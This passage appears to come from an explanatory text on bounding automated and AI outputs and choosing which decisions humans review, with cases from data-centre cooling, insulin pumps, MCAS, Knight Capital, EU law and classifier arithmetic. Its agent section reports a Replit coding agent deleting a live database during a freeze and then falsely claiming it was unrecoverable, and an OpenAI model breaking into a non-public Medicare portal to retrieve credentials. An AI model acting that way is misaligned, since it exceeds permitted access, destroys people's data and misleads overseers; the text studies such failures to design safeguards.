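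Clamping is most dangerous when no one is told it has happened. If a heating system has an upper limit of 24 degrees, a model that outputs 24.5 and one that outputs 9,000 both produce a setting of 24. If the software records only the setting, the log shows a steady, plausible temperature, and staff will assume it is the model's output. They may discover the fault only when someone raises the limit or uses the model elsewhere without one.

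The remedy is to record *a* beside *u*, count how often they differ, and suspend the model if the count rises. The count is a useful warning about an opaque system because nobody has to interpret the model. It can also help during training, where Krasowski and colleagues found that performance improved when they deducted reward each time the safety check engaged.

### Cooling a data centre

Google has combined many of these measures in one controller. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for cooling data centres. Operators said carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and asked whether the system could make similar savings without manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which adjusts the cooling directly.

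Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The software selects the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy the safety constraints the operators wrote. It sends the selected actions to the data centre, where a local control system checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

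This double check is one of eight safety mechanisms. Another estimates the system's confidence in each possible action and eliminates those with low confidence. While the controller runs, the software monitors it for violations and keeps the cloud and the data centre in constant communication. If the controller violates a constraint, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state, and another mechanism smooths the change to avoid jolting the equipment. Conventional rules can take over the cooling, and operators can override the AI at any time.

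Checking twice helps because a fault in the cloud software need not affect the local system. It helps less if the people who wrote both lists overlooked the same danger, or if both checks rely on the same broken sensor.

Google measured a 12% improvement in the energy needed for each unit of cooling when direct AI control began, and about 30% nine months later, both relative to the data centres' performance before AI control. Google could probably have saved more, because it deliberately kept the controller within a narrower range of settings than the equipment could handle. Within that range, the controller still learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling and amazed one operator. A rule that allowed only actions whose reasons the staff already understood might have blocked this method.

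These are the company's own figures from 2018. They show that a tightly bounded controller can still be useful, but Gamble and Gao do not report how often the bounds blocked an action, so the figures do not show how much danger the bounds removed. Cooling is also a favourable case because the operators knew which conditions the servers could tolerate, a conventional control system was already in place, and no decision subject needed an explanation.

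### Insulin

A single limit works less well when the safe value differs from person to person. Automated insulin systems treat diabetes with a glucose sensor, a pump and software that sets how much insulin the pump delivers. Too much insulin can make blood glucose fall so low that the patient loses consciousness or dies, while too little leaves it high, which damages the body over time.

Suppose a small child needs 10 units of insulin a day and an adult needs 100. Clinicians often estimate how much one unit will lower blood glucose, in millimoles per litre, by dividing 100 by the patient's daily total. By this rule, one unit lowers the child's glucose by about 10 and the adult's by about 1. To go from 15 to 6, the child needs 0.9 units and the adult needs 9.

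Suppose the manufacturer limits every correction to 2 units. The adult would receive less than a quarter of the dose he needs, while the child could receive more than twice hers, which might kill her. Raising the limit to 9 units would help the adult but allow the child ten times her proper dose, and no limit in between would be right for both.

A limit on insulin doses has to depend on the patient, for example as a share of their usual daily total. Someone must then enter the right total and update it as a child grows. Illness and exercise can also change how much insulin a patient needs from day to day.

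Even a limit that suits the patient has to take account of earlier doses, because insulin keeps working for hours. Five corrections of 0.9 units within an hour would each satisfy a limit of 1 unit but together give the child 4.5 units. The software needs a running total of the insulin still active. It also has to act early, because stopping the pump cannot remove insulin already in the body.

### Boeing's MCAS

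The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a limit on how far it could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, each time it activated, but no effective limit on the total movement. MCAS was rule-based automation, not AI. It moved the stabiliser to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610, and the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board.

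Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) concluded in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), quoted by AirInsight, that Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds during development and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement. The earlier limit was 0.6 degrees, according to a Seattle Times article reproduced in the forum thread *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*. The new limit allowed far more movement than Boeing's original safety assessment had assumed.

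MCAS stopped when the measured angle fell or when the pilots adjusted the stabiliser themselves (Bellamy, 2019). But if the faulty sensor still showed a steep angle, the software could start again and move the stabiliser up to another 2.5 degrees. In a hypothetical case where MCAS moved it 2.5 degrees four times and the pilots reversed 1.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser would end up 4 degrees out of position, although no single activation had exceeded the limit.

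Boeing had not examined this possibility. It classified an unintended activation as "major" rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". AirlineRatings reports that investigators found that, because of this lower rating, Boeing neither tested the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator nor looked at repeated activations. Boeing also followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

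A cap on the total movement would have addressed the repetition, and checking a second sensor would have addressed the false reading. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only the one on its own side, according to Code7700, a website for pilots. Boeing's later redesign compares the two and allows only one activation each time the angle becomes too steep.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had a limit on the account where its unwanted trades accumulated, but the limit was not connected to the software sending the orders. This software was also rule-based automation, not AI.

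The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how the failure happened. Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the market. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, which was still on the eighth server. That function had originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares for the customer. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count, and it had never tested the function again.

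When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

A limit on the size of each order would not have helped, since the trades averaged only about 100 shares. Knight had a price limit, which blocked orders more than 9.5% away from the best price in the market. It did not apply to the 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened, and it would not have stopped any order close to the market price anyway.

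The account's limit was $2 million. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, they increased by about $2.5 million a second, so a cap that stopped new orders automatically would have taken effect almost at once. Knight relied instead on people watching a screen that did not show the limits or generate alerts, and that gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

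While the orders continued, Knight's technicians searched for the cause. They guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers that had been working properly. This activated the old function on those servers too. An automatic cap that shut down trading would have stopped the losses without anyone having to find the cause first. Knight already had such a cap for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

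### Limits required by law

American law already required such a cap. When the SEC (2010) adopted its *market access rule*, it gave the example of an algorithm without controls that sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The rule covers brokers with direct access to a stock exchange. Their controls must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits for each customer and for the firm. They must also block orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price, size or duplication. The controls must work before an order reaches the market, and with limited exceptions the broker must control them directly rather than leave them to its customers. Each year the broker must review the controls and its chief executive must certify them.

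Brokers had to comply with the rule from July 2011, more than a year before Knight's losses. Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. They had listed its existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

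European law describes the bounds in more detail. The main provisions for trading firms are in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the EU's technical standards that also appears in UK legislation. They correspond closely to the formulas above:

| Type of bound | What the firm must have |
|---|---|
| Range | Limits on the price, value and volume of each order |
| Rate | A maximum number of messages to the market about placing, changing or cancelling orders |
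| Total | Automatic shutdown after a set number of repeated executions, and blocks on orders that threaten the firm's own risk limits |

After a shutdown for repeated executions, the system stays off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. A firm can override its controls to submit a blocked order, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management department has to verify the override, and a designated person has to authorise it. Without this procedure, a trader in a hurry could override every block without considering the reason for it.

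*Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, requires trading venues to block orders with an unacceptable price or an unusually large value or volume. An order therefore passes checks at both the firm and the venue, much as Google's cooling instructions pass checks in the cloud and on site.

The regulations let firms choose most of the limit values, so a firm can technically comply with limits too loose to stop anything. Supervisors have also applied the requirements differently. In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, issued a non-binding briefing to make supervision more consistent, including for firms that use AI in trading (ESMA, 2026).

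These limits apply regardless of why an algorithm placed an order, but European rules separately require a firm's compliance staff to have a general understanding of how its algorithms operate.

The legal limits are mainly meant to protect the firm and the stability of the market. Other investors benefit when the limits work, but they have no guarantee of a fair price on any particular trade. During Knight's 45 minutes, the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while its orders made up over half the trading in them. Some of the people who traded with Knight got a worse price than they would have otherwise.

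## Bounds on text and on the actions of software agents

Ordinary code can compare the price and quantity in a share order with a limit. Text written by a language model has no such numbers, and whether it does harm depends on what it means, who reads it and what they do next. "Give 9 units of insulin now" would be correct advice for the adult in the earlier example but could kill the child. Code can find the 9, but the sentence doesn't identify the patient.

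Clamping, which replaces an unacceptable output with the nearest acceptable one, does not work on sentences. Removing "not" from "Do not take these tablets with alcohol" reverses its meaning, so an unsafe sentence has no nearest safe one. Nobody can list the acceptable sentences in advance either, because a model that builds text from 50,000 word fragments can produce about 10⁹⁴ different passages of only 20 fragments.

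Operators therefore combine two kinds of bound. An *exact bound* is a rule that ordinary code can check, such as whether a payment is below £200. A *judged bound* uses another model to decide whether an output is acceptable. OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act*, a page about the company's compliance with that law, lists both kinds among its measures against illegal and harmful content. The blocklists and hash-matching are exact bounds. In its simplest form, hash-matching computes a short code from a file and compares it with the codes of files already known to be illegal, so it cannot recognise new material. OpenAI's content classifiers and reasoning models can assess new material but can misjudge it.

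### Exact bounds

Exact bounds are most useful for an *agent*, a system in which a language model pursues a goal by using software tools. To delete a file or pay a customer, the model must write a request in a set format, which a separate program carries out before returning the result. That program can check the request before acting on it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) calls such checks *action control*. Access control determines which data an agent may reach. Action control also limits which tools and actions it may use, and applies when the agent acts. An agent's request is much easier to check than ordinary prose because it has parts that code can read, such as the name of a tool, an amount of money or an email address.

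Suppose the online shop from the previous section now has an agent that answers customers' emails. It can look up orders, pay refunds and close accounts. The shop could use six kinds of exact bound:

| Bound | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer format | Every refund decision must be "pay", "refuse" or "refer to a person" | The agent refuses a customer who is owed money |
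| List of permitted tools | The agent has no tool for changing prices | The agent misuses a tool it does have |
| Spending cap | Refunds stop at £5,000 an hour | The agent pays the wrong people less than that |
| Read-only access | The agent can read order records but not edit them | The agent copies private details into an email |
| Isolated environment | The agent runs on a computer that cannot reach the payroll system | The agent damages something it can reach |
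| Delay before an irreversible step | A closed account stays recoverable for seven days | Nobody notices the mistake within a week |

Software can enforce a fixed format as the model writes by removing every option except the permitted answers. This resembles the masking method that Krasowski and colleagues tested on controllers.

When one of these bounds blocks a request, the shop can give a true reason, for example that refunds have reached the hourly cap. However, the bounds do little to limit the content of the emails. Code can check that a message is going to the customer's own address, but not whether it promises a refund the shop does not owe.

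### Judged bounds

The shop would need a judged bound to check what the emails mean. Usually a model called a *classifier* scores how likely each output is to be harmful, and software blocks the output if the score reaches a threshold.

Some text can do far more harm than a mistaken promise. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A list of forbidden words would be a poor safeguard here because a student's biology essay may use many of the same words as dangerous instructions.

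Suppose a model produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the acceptable ones:

| | Harmful outputs | Acceptable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | about 5,000 |
| Allowed | 5 | about 994,900 |

Fewer than two in every hundred blocked outputs are harmful. Acceptable outputs are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces thousands of mistakes. If *p* is the share of outputs that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly blocks, then

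share of blocked outputs that are harmful = cp / (cp + f(1 − p))

With the numbers above, about 1.9% of blocked outputs would actually be harmful. If one output in a hundred were harmful instead of one in ten thousand, the share would be about 66% with the same filter. A customer therefore cannot tell from a developer's test results what share of its blocked messages will be mistakes unless it also knows how common harmful outputs are in its own use.

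A single accuracy figure can be even more misleading. This filter classifies about 99.5% of outputs correctly, but a filter that blocked nothing would score 99.99%. A catch rate alone is no better, because a filter that blocked everything would catch every harmful output.

Wrongful blocks are easier to count than misses. Staff could read all or a sample of the blocked outputs and see which were acceptable, but the five misses are somewhere among nearly a million allowed outputs. Developers can instead estimate the catch rate from a prepared set of harmful examples, though a small set gives an imprecise estimate. If a filter catches 95 out of 100 examples, its true rate on similar material could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Its rate on real conversations could be lower still if they differ from the examples.

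Operators can move the threshold to reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Suppose a stricter setting catches 99 of the 100 harmful outputs but wrongly blocks 3% of the acceptable ones. It stops four more harmful outputs but blocks about 25,000 more acceptable ones, which is more than 6,000 for each additional harmful output stopped. That could be justified for blocking weapons instructions but hardly for blocking rude emails.

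A second, slower classifier could recheck everything the first one blocks. If it released 90% of the wrongly blocked outputs and 2% of the harmful ones, wrongful blocks would fall from 5,000 to 500, and the system would still stop about 93 harmful outputs. But the second classifier could not catch the five harmful outputs that the first one missed.

Wrongful blocks probably affect some users more than others. A nurse who asks about overdoses every day will probably be blocked wrongly far more often than someone who asks for recipes. She may be unable to find out why, because the classifier is usually a neural network and as opaque as the model it checks. A judged bound therefore protects people from one system's unexplained outputs by subjecting them to the unexplained decisions of a second system. The nurse needs a fallback, such as a way to reach a person.

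### Replit's deleted database

Operators can also write a restriction into the model's instructions. The instruction is part of the model's input, and it may make an action less likely without making it impossible. It is not an output bound, because nothing outside the model enforces it.

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people build apps by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reports that, during a declared freeze meant to prevent any changes to the live system, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. SaaStr, the business community that Lemkin founded, later counted eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters.

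The agent was still technically able to change live data throughout the freeze. SaaStr had not realised that the app used one database for both experiments and real records. It concluded that nobody could have enforced a true freeze on Replit's platform at the time.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked after its database queries came back empty. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. That false claim is a good reason to doubt the story about panic too. Replit did not need to know whether the story was true to prevent a repeat. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate experimental databases from live ones, improve its tools for restoring data and add a mode in which the agent could only plan.

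The company's current documentation, Replit's *Development and production databases*, describes several exact bounds:

- The agent can read live data through a copy, but cannot change the live database.
- Changes to the structure of the live database take effect only when the user publishes the app and approves them.
- If a user removes a live database, Replit keeps it for seven days before deleting it permanently.

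The agent could still ignore an instruction to stop changing code, and SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. But these bounds kept the agent from directly deleting the live records even if it ignored the instruction. Some older apps lacked this protection for much longer. Under Replit's previous system, an app copied from another could share the original's database, including the live data. Replit shut down those shared databases in June 2026, more than ten months after the incident.

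### The Medicare portal

Also in June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the incident and for how it handled it.

The task was harmless. OpenAI had asked the model how much the government spends per head on skin medicines in different parts of the state of Victoria, according to the statement reproduced at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). The company intended its models to answer such questions from published statistics. When this model had trouble finding the figure, it entered a non-public part of the portal, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

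A filter on the model's final answer would probably have found nothing wrong, because the answer would have been a figure about skin medicines. The harm came from what the model did while looking for that figure. Read-only access would have stopped it from writing files but not from retrieving credentials. OpenAI intended the model to use published sources, but that intention, like Lemkin's warnings, was not a bound, because the model's live internet connection allowed it to do much more.

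The organisation that an agent connects to can also enforce bounds. OpenAI's agents tried and failed to get past access controls while collecting data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The material they downloaded appears to have been public.

Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported in October that OpenAI would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, explains that the models now work with a stored version of the web. If the isolation works, a model in training cannot enter a live government portal, whatever its task or method. But the rule covers only training, and many products need live access, such as an agent that books train tickets on a railway's website.

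OpenAI also promised more monitoring and, according to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, an "immediate intervention" system for unauthorised actions by agents. These measures can cover live use too, but they depend on recognising that an action is unauthorised. In the Medicare case, the access happened on 18 June, but OpenAI learned of it only in August, Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. A seven-day recovery period like Replit's would have expired long before anyone noticed. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access, by writing to a publicly listed email address.

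The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that the immediate damage mattered less than what the incident revealed about Australia's preparedness. It found OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider making incident reports compulsory, with deadlines. In November, the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

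### What each permission costs

Removing a permission prevents useful work as well as harm. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's user forum, one customer accepted the "really good reasons" for separate databases but found them annoying during rapid development and asked for the old arrangement back. Another suggested connecting the published app to the experimental database, which would have given the agent access to live data again. A bound that often obstructs work may not stay in place for long.

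Suppose that letting an agent edit a company's live database saves £10,000 a year in staff time, and that losing the database would cost £2 million. The permission pays for itself only if the chance of losing the database is below 0.5% a year. Nobody can establish that the chance is this low from an opaque model's reasons or from a few years without an accident. The company could limit the agent to read-only access, which might preserve most of the saving, or keep a reliable backup, which would reduce the cost of a deletion.

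Deciding which combinations of permissions are safe is harder, because a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. If the shop's agent may read customer records and send emails, it can send the whole customer list to a stranger. A total cap works against many small payments but not against leaks of private information, because a single email can contain all of it.

The shop could make the bound depend on what the agent has already done. For example, once the agent had read a customer's record, the software could block all outgoing email. That would prevent the leak, but the agent could no longer look up an order and reply to the customer about it. A better rule would let the agent read one customer's record at a time and email only the address on that record. Even then, it could send that customer false information.

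Checking every possible sequence of actions is not practical. An agent with 20 tools can use them in about ten trillion different sequences over ten steps, not counting the different amounts, files and addresses it could choose. Protecting the thing that must not change is usually easier. Replit, for example, gives its agent no means of editing live data directly.

Replit's agent can still affect live data indirectly. It is free to change the experimental database, and may delete a column there. When the user next publishes the app, the same column is deleted from the live database, along with any customer data in it. Replit warns the user about changes that could remove data and lets them test the app on a copy first. After that, the data is safe only if the user understands the warning before approving the change.

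## Choosing which decisions a person reviews

Replit's users have to approve a change to the live database before it takes effect. This human review is practical because a user publishes an app only now and then. Other operators make far more decisions than their staff can review. If a lender decides 100,000 applications a year and a review takes ten minutes, reviewing them all would take about 16,700 hours, a year's work for roughly ten full-time employees. Reviewing one application in twenty would take one employee about half a year. The lender therefore has to choose which decisions its staff will review and how.

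### Four arrangements

Under *approval of every output*, no output takes effect until a person accepts it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that marks suspected bleeding on brain scans, while a radiologist interprets each image and makes the diagnosis. This arrangement is the slowest, and although a person reads every output, they can still miss errors.

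Under *monitoring with power to stop*, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can halt it. This suits continuous processes such as Google's data centre cooling, where nobody could approve every adjustment. It works only if the person reacts in time, which Knight Capital's staff failed to do. Stopping the system must also be safe. Google warns that switching off an AI monitoring system without a credible alternative could endanger the public, and recommends that organisations agree on a backup and an approval procedure beforehand.

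Under *referral of exceptions*, the system decides most cases and passes the rest to a person. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives the example of a welfare system that alerts an official when an applicant's income records conflict with the income they declared. The EDPS warns that operators often assume such handovers will happen automatically. A system may register high uncertainty and continue anyway unless its designers have built a mechanism to refer the case to a person.

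*Checks on a sample* usually come after the decisions have taken effect. They can correct only the sampled cases, but they also show how the system behaves overall. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and point out that it can reveal unfair treatment of a group across many decisions. A reviewer who reads one refusal at a time might miss the pattern.

Organisations can combine these arrangements. YouTube's reviewers examine videos that either its software or its users have flagged. Google reports that YouTube removed 7.8 million videos between July and September 2018, and that its AI systems had flagged 81% of them first. If reviewers had looked only at what the software flagged, many of the other 1.5 million or so videos might have stayed up.

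### Selecting by stakes

An operator can send the most serious decisions to a person, whatever the model outputs. Google suggests asking whether a decision materially affects someone's life, as decisions about credit, housing and medical treatment do. It also advises having a person review any decision to reduce an existing customer's service before the company acts on it. Google would never leave the verdict or sentence in a criminal trial to an AI system, even one shown to reduce bias.

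Google adds that reviewing every decision in these areas by hand would be too slow to serve people at scale. Stakes alone therefore give the lender little help, since all 100,000 of its decisions are about credit. It can do better by combining the stakes with the chance of a mistake. Let *e* be the chance that an output is wrong, *q* the chance that a reviewer would correct a wrong output, *L* the harm the error would do and *c* the cost of a review. Ignoring any new mistakes the reviewer might make, a review is worth its cost if

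e × q × L > c

Suppose a review costs £5 and reviewers correct 70% of the errors they see. If a decision on a £200 refund has a 2% chance of being wrong, a review prevents an average loss of £2.80, which is less than the review costs. If wrongly closing a business account would do £20,000 of harm, a review is worth £14 even if the chance of error is only 0.1%.

Which decisions a person should review depends on whose harm *L* includes. A wrongly refused applicant may lose the house she was about to buy, while the lender loses only its profit on one loan. A lender that counts only its own losses will check doubtful approvals carefully and let doubtful refusals stand without review.

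### Selecting by confidence

The lender also needs an estimate of *e* for each application. Many models give each possible answer a score between 0 and 1, and operators often treat the highest score as the model's *confidence*. The score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 90% of answers with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. The lender needs calibrated scores to use the formula above, but uncalibrated scores can still help it choose cases for review if wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones.

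The operator sets a threshold *t*. Outputs with a confidence of at least *t* take effect automatically, and the others go to a person. Two figures describe the result:

share decided automatically = released decisions / all decisions

error rate among them = wrong released decisions / released decisions

A higher confidence threshold reduces the share of decisions made automatically. It usually also reduces their error rate, but only if confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

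Suppose that 2,000 of the lender's 100,000 decisions are wrong. It sends the 5,000 least confident to its staff, and 1,200 of the errors are among them:

| | Decisions | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a person | 5,000 | 1,200 | 24% |
| Released automatically | 95,000 | 800 | 0.84% |
| All decisions | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% |

This is a good use of the reviewers' time because nearly one in four of the files they open contains an error. A random selection of 5,000 files would contain only about 100 errors. If the reviewers corrected all 1,200, the lender's overall error rate would fall from 2% to 0.8%. If they corrected 70%, 360 of those errors would remain, and the lender would have 1,160 errors in total. The next section covers how many errors reviewers catch in practice.

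Even good reviewers can't catch the 800 errors in the released decisions, because they never see those decisions. Google warned in 2019 that a person in the loop is in many instances not the fail-safe that many people want and expect. People can seldom check every recommendation, so in practice they check only those below a probability threshold and miss fundamental mistakes that the system makes with high confidence.

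The lender could raise the threshold and review more, but each additional review would probably find less. The first two rows below repeat the example, and the last two continue it with further invented figures:

| Decisions reviewed | Errors released | Error rate among released decisions | Extra reviews for each extra error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 2% | – |
| 5,000 | 800 | 0.84% | about 4 |
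| 20,000 | 400 | 0.5% | about 38 |
| 50,000 | 200 | 0.4% | 150 |

Even after reviewing half of all its decisions, this lender would still release 200 errors.

Confident errors can also share a cause. Suppose a fault in the lender's software records one month's pay as a year's income for everyone whose employer uses a certain payroll company. The model refuses these applicants with high confidence, and the refusals would be reasonable if the incomes were correct. The confidence score reflects how clearly the recorded data point to an answer, not whether the data are true. A rule that sends only low-confidence decisions to a person would therefore let all these refusals through without review.

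### Conformal prediction

The lender could choose its threshold by trial and error, or it could set one from past cases using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed. The method produces a set of answers instead of a single one, with a mathematical guarantee that the set is likely to include the right answer. It uses only the model's scores, so it works with any model, including an opaque one.

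In the lender's case, the question is whether an applicant will repay. The method has four steps:

1. The lender takes 999 past cases that it did not use for training and whose outcomes it knows.
2. For each case, it calculates how badly the model did: 1 minus the score the model gave to what really happened. If the model gave "will repay" a score of 0.9 and the borrower repaid, the result is 0.1.
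3. It chooses an acceptable miss rate, say 5%, and sorts the results from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the 950th. In general, with *n* cases and a miss rate of α, it is the result in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For each new applicant, it keeps every answer whose result would be no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.8. The lender keeps any answer that the model scores at 0.2 or higher. If an applicant scores 0.9 for "will repay" and 0.1 for "will not repay", only the first answer remains, and the lender can decide automatically. If the scores are 0.7 and 0.3, both answers remain, and the case goes to a person. A poor model would leave both answers in most cases, so a person would have to review most of them.

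The set is guaranteed to include the true answer at least 95% of the time, on average, if the new cases are like those used for calibration. This means that someone given the old and new cases shuffled together could not tell from the data which were which.

This guarantee limits the miss rate across all applicants, but the error rate among automatic decisions can be higher. A set that contains both answers cannot be wrong, so every miss occurs in a case with a single answer, which the lender decides automatically. Suppose that 8,000 of 10,000 new applicants get a single answer. A 5% miss rate allows about 500 misses, all among those 8,000, so the error rate among automatic decisions could reach 6.25% without breaking the guarantee.

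The 5% miss rate is also an average over all applicants. If the method misses for 3% of 9,000 applicants from a majority group and 23% of 1,000 from a minority group, it misses for 500 of the 10,000, or 5%. The lender can calibrate separately for each group if it knows who belongs to which group and has enough past cases from each, but that still gives no guarantee for any particular applicant.

The guarantee can fail when conditions change. If the lender calibrated in good years and a recession follows, more borrowers will default than the old cases suggested, and the true miss rate could be well above 5%. The lender also has no outcomes for the people it refused, so its calibration cases leave out many of the applicants whom the model is most likely to treat unfairly.

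### Selecting at random

A random check gives every released decision the same chance of review, whatever confidence score the model assigned it. Confident errors therefore appear in the sample about as often as they do among all released decisions.

Suppose the lender randomly selects 1% of the 95,000 decisions it released. Its staff examine these 950 files and should find about 8 errors, if they recognise every error they see. Multiplying by 100 gives an estimate of 800 errors among all the released decisions. With only 8 errors in the sample, the true total could plausibly be from about 350 to 1,600. A sample four times as large, with 32 errors, would narrow the range to between about 550 and 1,100.

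The lender now knows roughly how many hidden errors it has, but correcting the 8 it found leaves 792. Each of the 8 took about 119 reviews to find, compared with about 4 for each error among the low-confidence cases. The staff would have to read about 47,500 files to find half of the 800 errors by random review.

Random checks prevent more errors when the lender uses them to find causes. If three of the eight files have the same impossible income figure, staff can trace the payroll fault and correct every decision it affected. If the count jumps to 25 errors in a later sample of the same size, the lender has good reason to suspend automatic decisions even before finding the cause.

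Small samples can miss rare faults. If a fault affects only 50 of the released decisions, there is about a 60% chance that a 1% sample will include none of them. Small samples can also miss errors that are concentrated in a small group. A group that makes up 2% of the released decisions would contribute about 19 files to the sample. Even if the model were wrong about 5% of that group, far more often than for other applicants, there would be a 38% chance of finding no error in those files. The lender can select extra files from small groups and allow for this when it estimates the total.

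A review is also limited by how well the reviewer can determine the right answer, and a loan officer rereading a refusal cannot know whether the applicant would have repaid. The lender could learn more by lending to a small random share of the people its model would refuse. Some would default, which would cost the lender money, but it would get direct evidence of how many refusals are wrong.

### European law

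Whether the law requires human review depends mostly on the kind of decision and what part a person played in making it. A low overall error rate does not satisfy this requirement.

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The National Law Review describes it as a prohibition with exceptions, which include the person's consent and decisions necessary for a contract. Under those two exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene. In the example above, the lender's reviewers handle 5,000 applications, but the other 95,000 decisions are fully automated, so the lender would need an exception for them.

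Two organisations may not be able to avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay, and banks use its scores when they decide on loans. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions and it made none. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument and ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. The court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes this as giving the score a determining role. The court left it to a German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

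According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, the difficult question was whether a score could be a decision at all. Nobody disputed that the scores were automatic or that refusing credit was serious enough for Article 22 to apply. The ruling concerned two separate companies, but a similar problem arises within one organisation when an employee signs whatever the system recommends. The EDPS proposes that organisations treat a system as autonomous if their staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

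Breaking Article 22 can lead to a large fine. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of almost €825 million against Uber. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber automatically suspended drivers whom its systems flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that "these decisions should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The fine also covered Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and the courts have not made a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

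Article 22 may change. The campaign group EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states dropped a proposal to weaken the article. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that in October 2026 the member states agreed their negotiating position on wider changes to the GDPR. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing article continues to apply.

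Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems, a category that includes most systems for credit scoring and hiring. Developers must build these systems so that overseers can interpret the outputs, override them and stop the system. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

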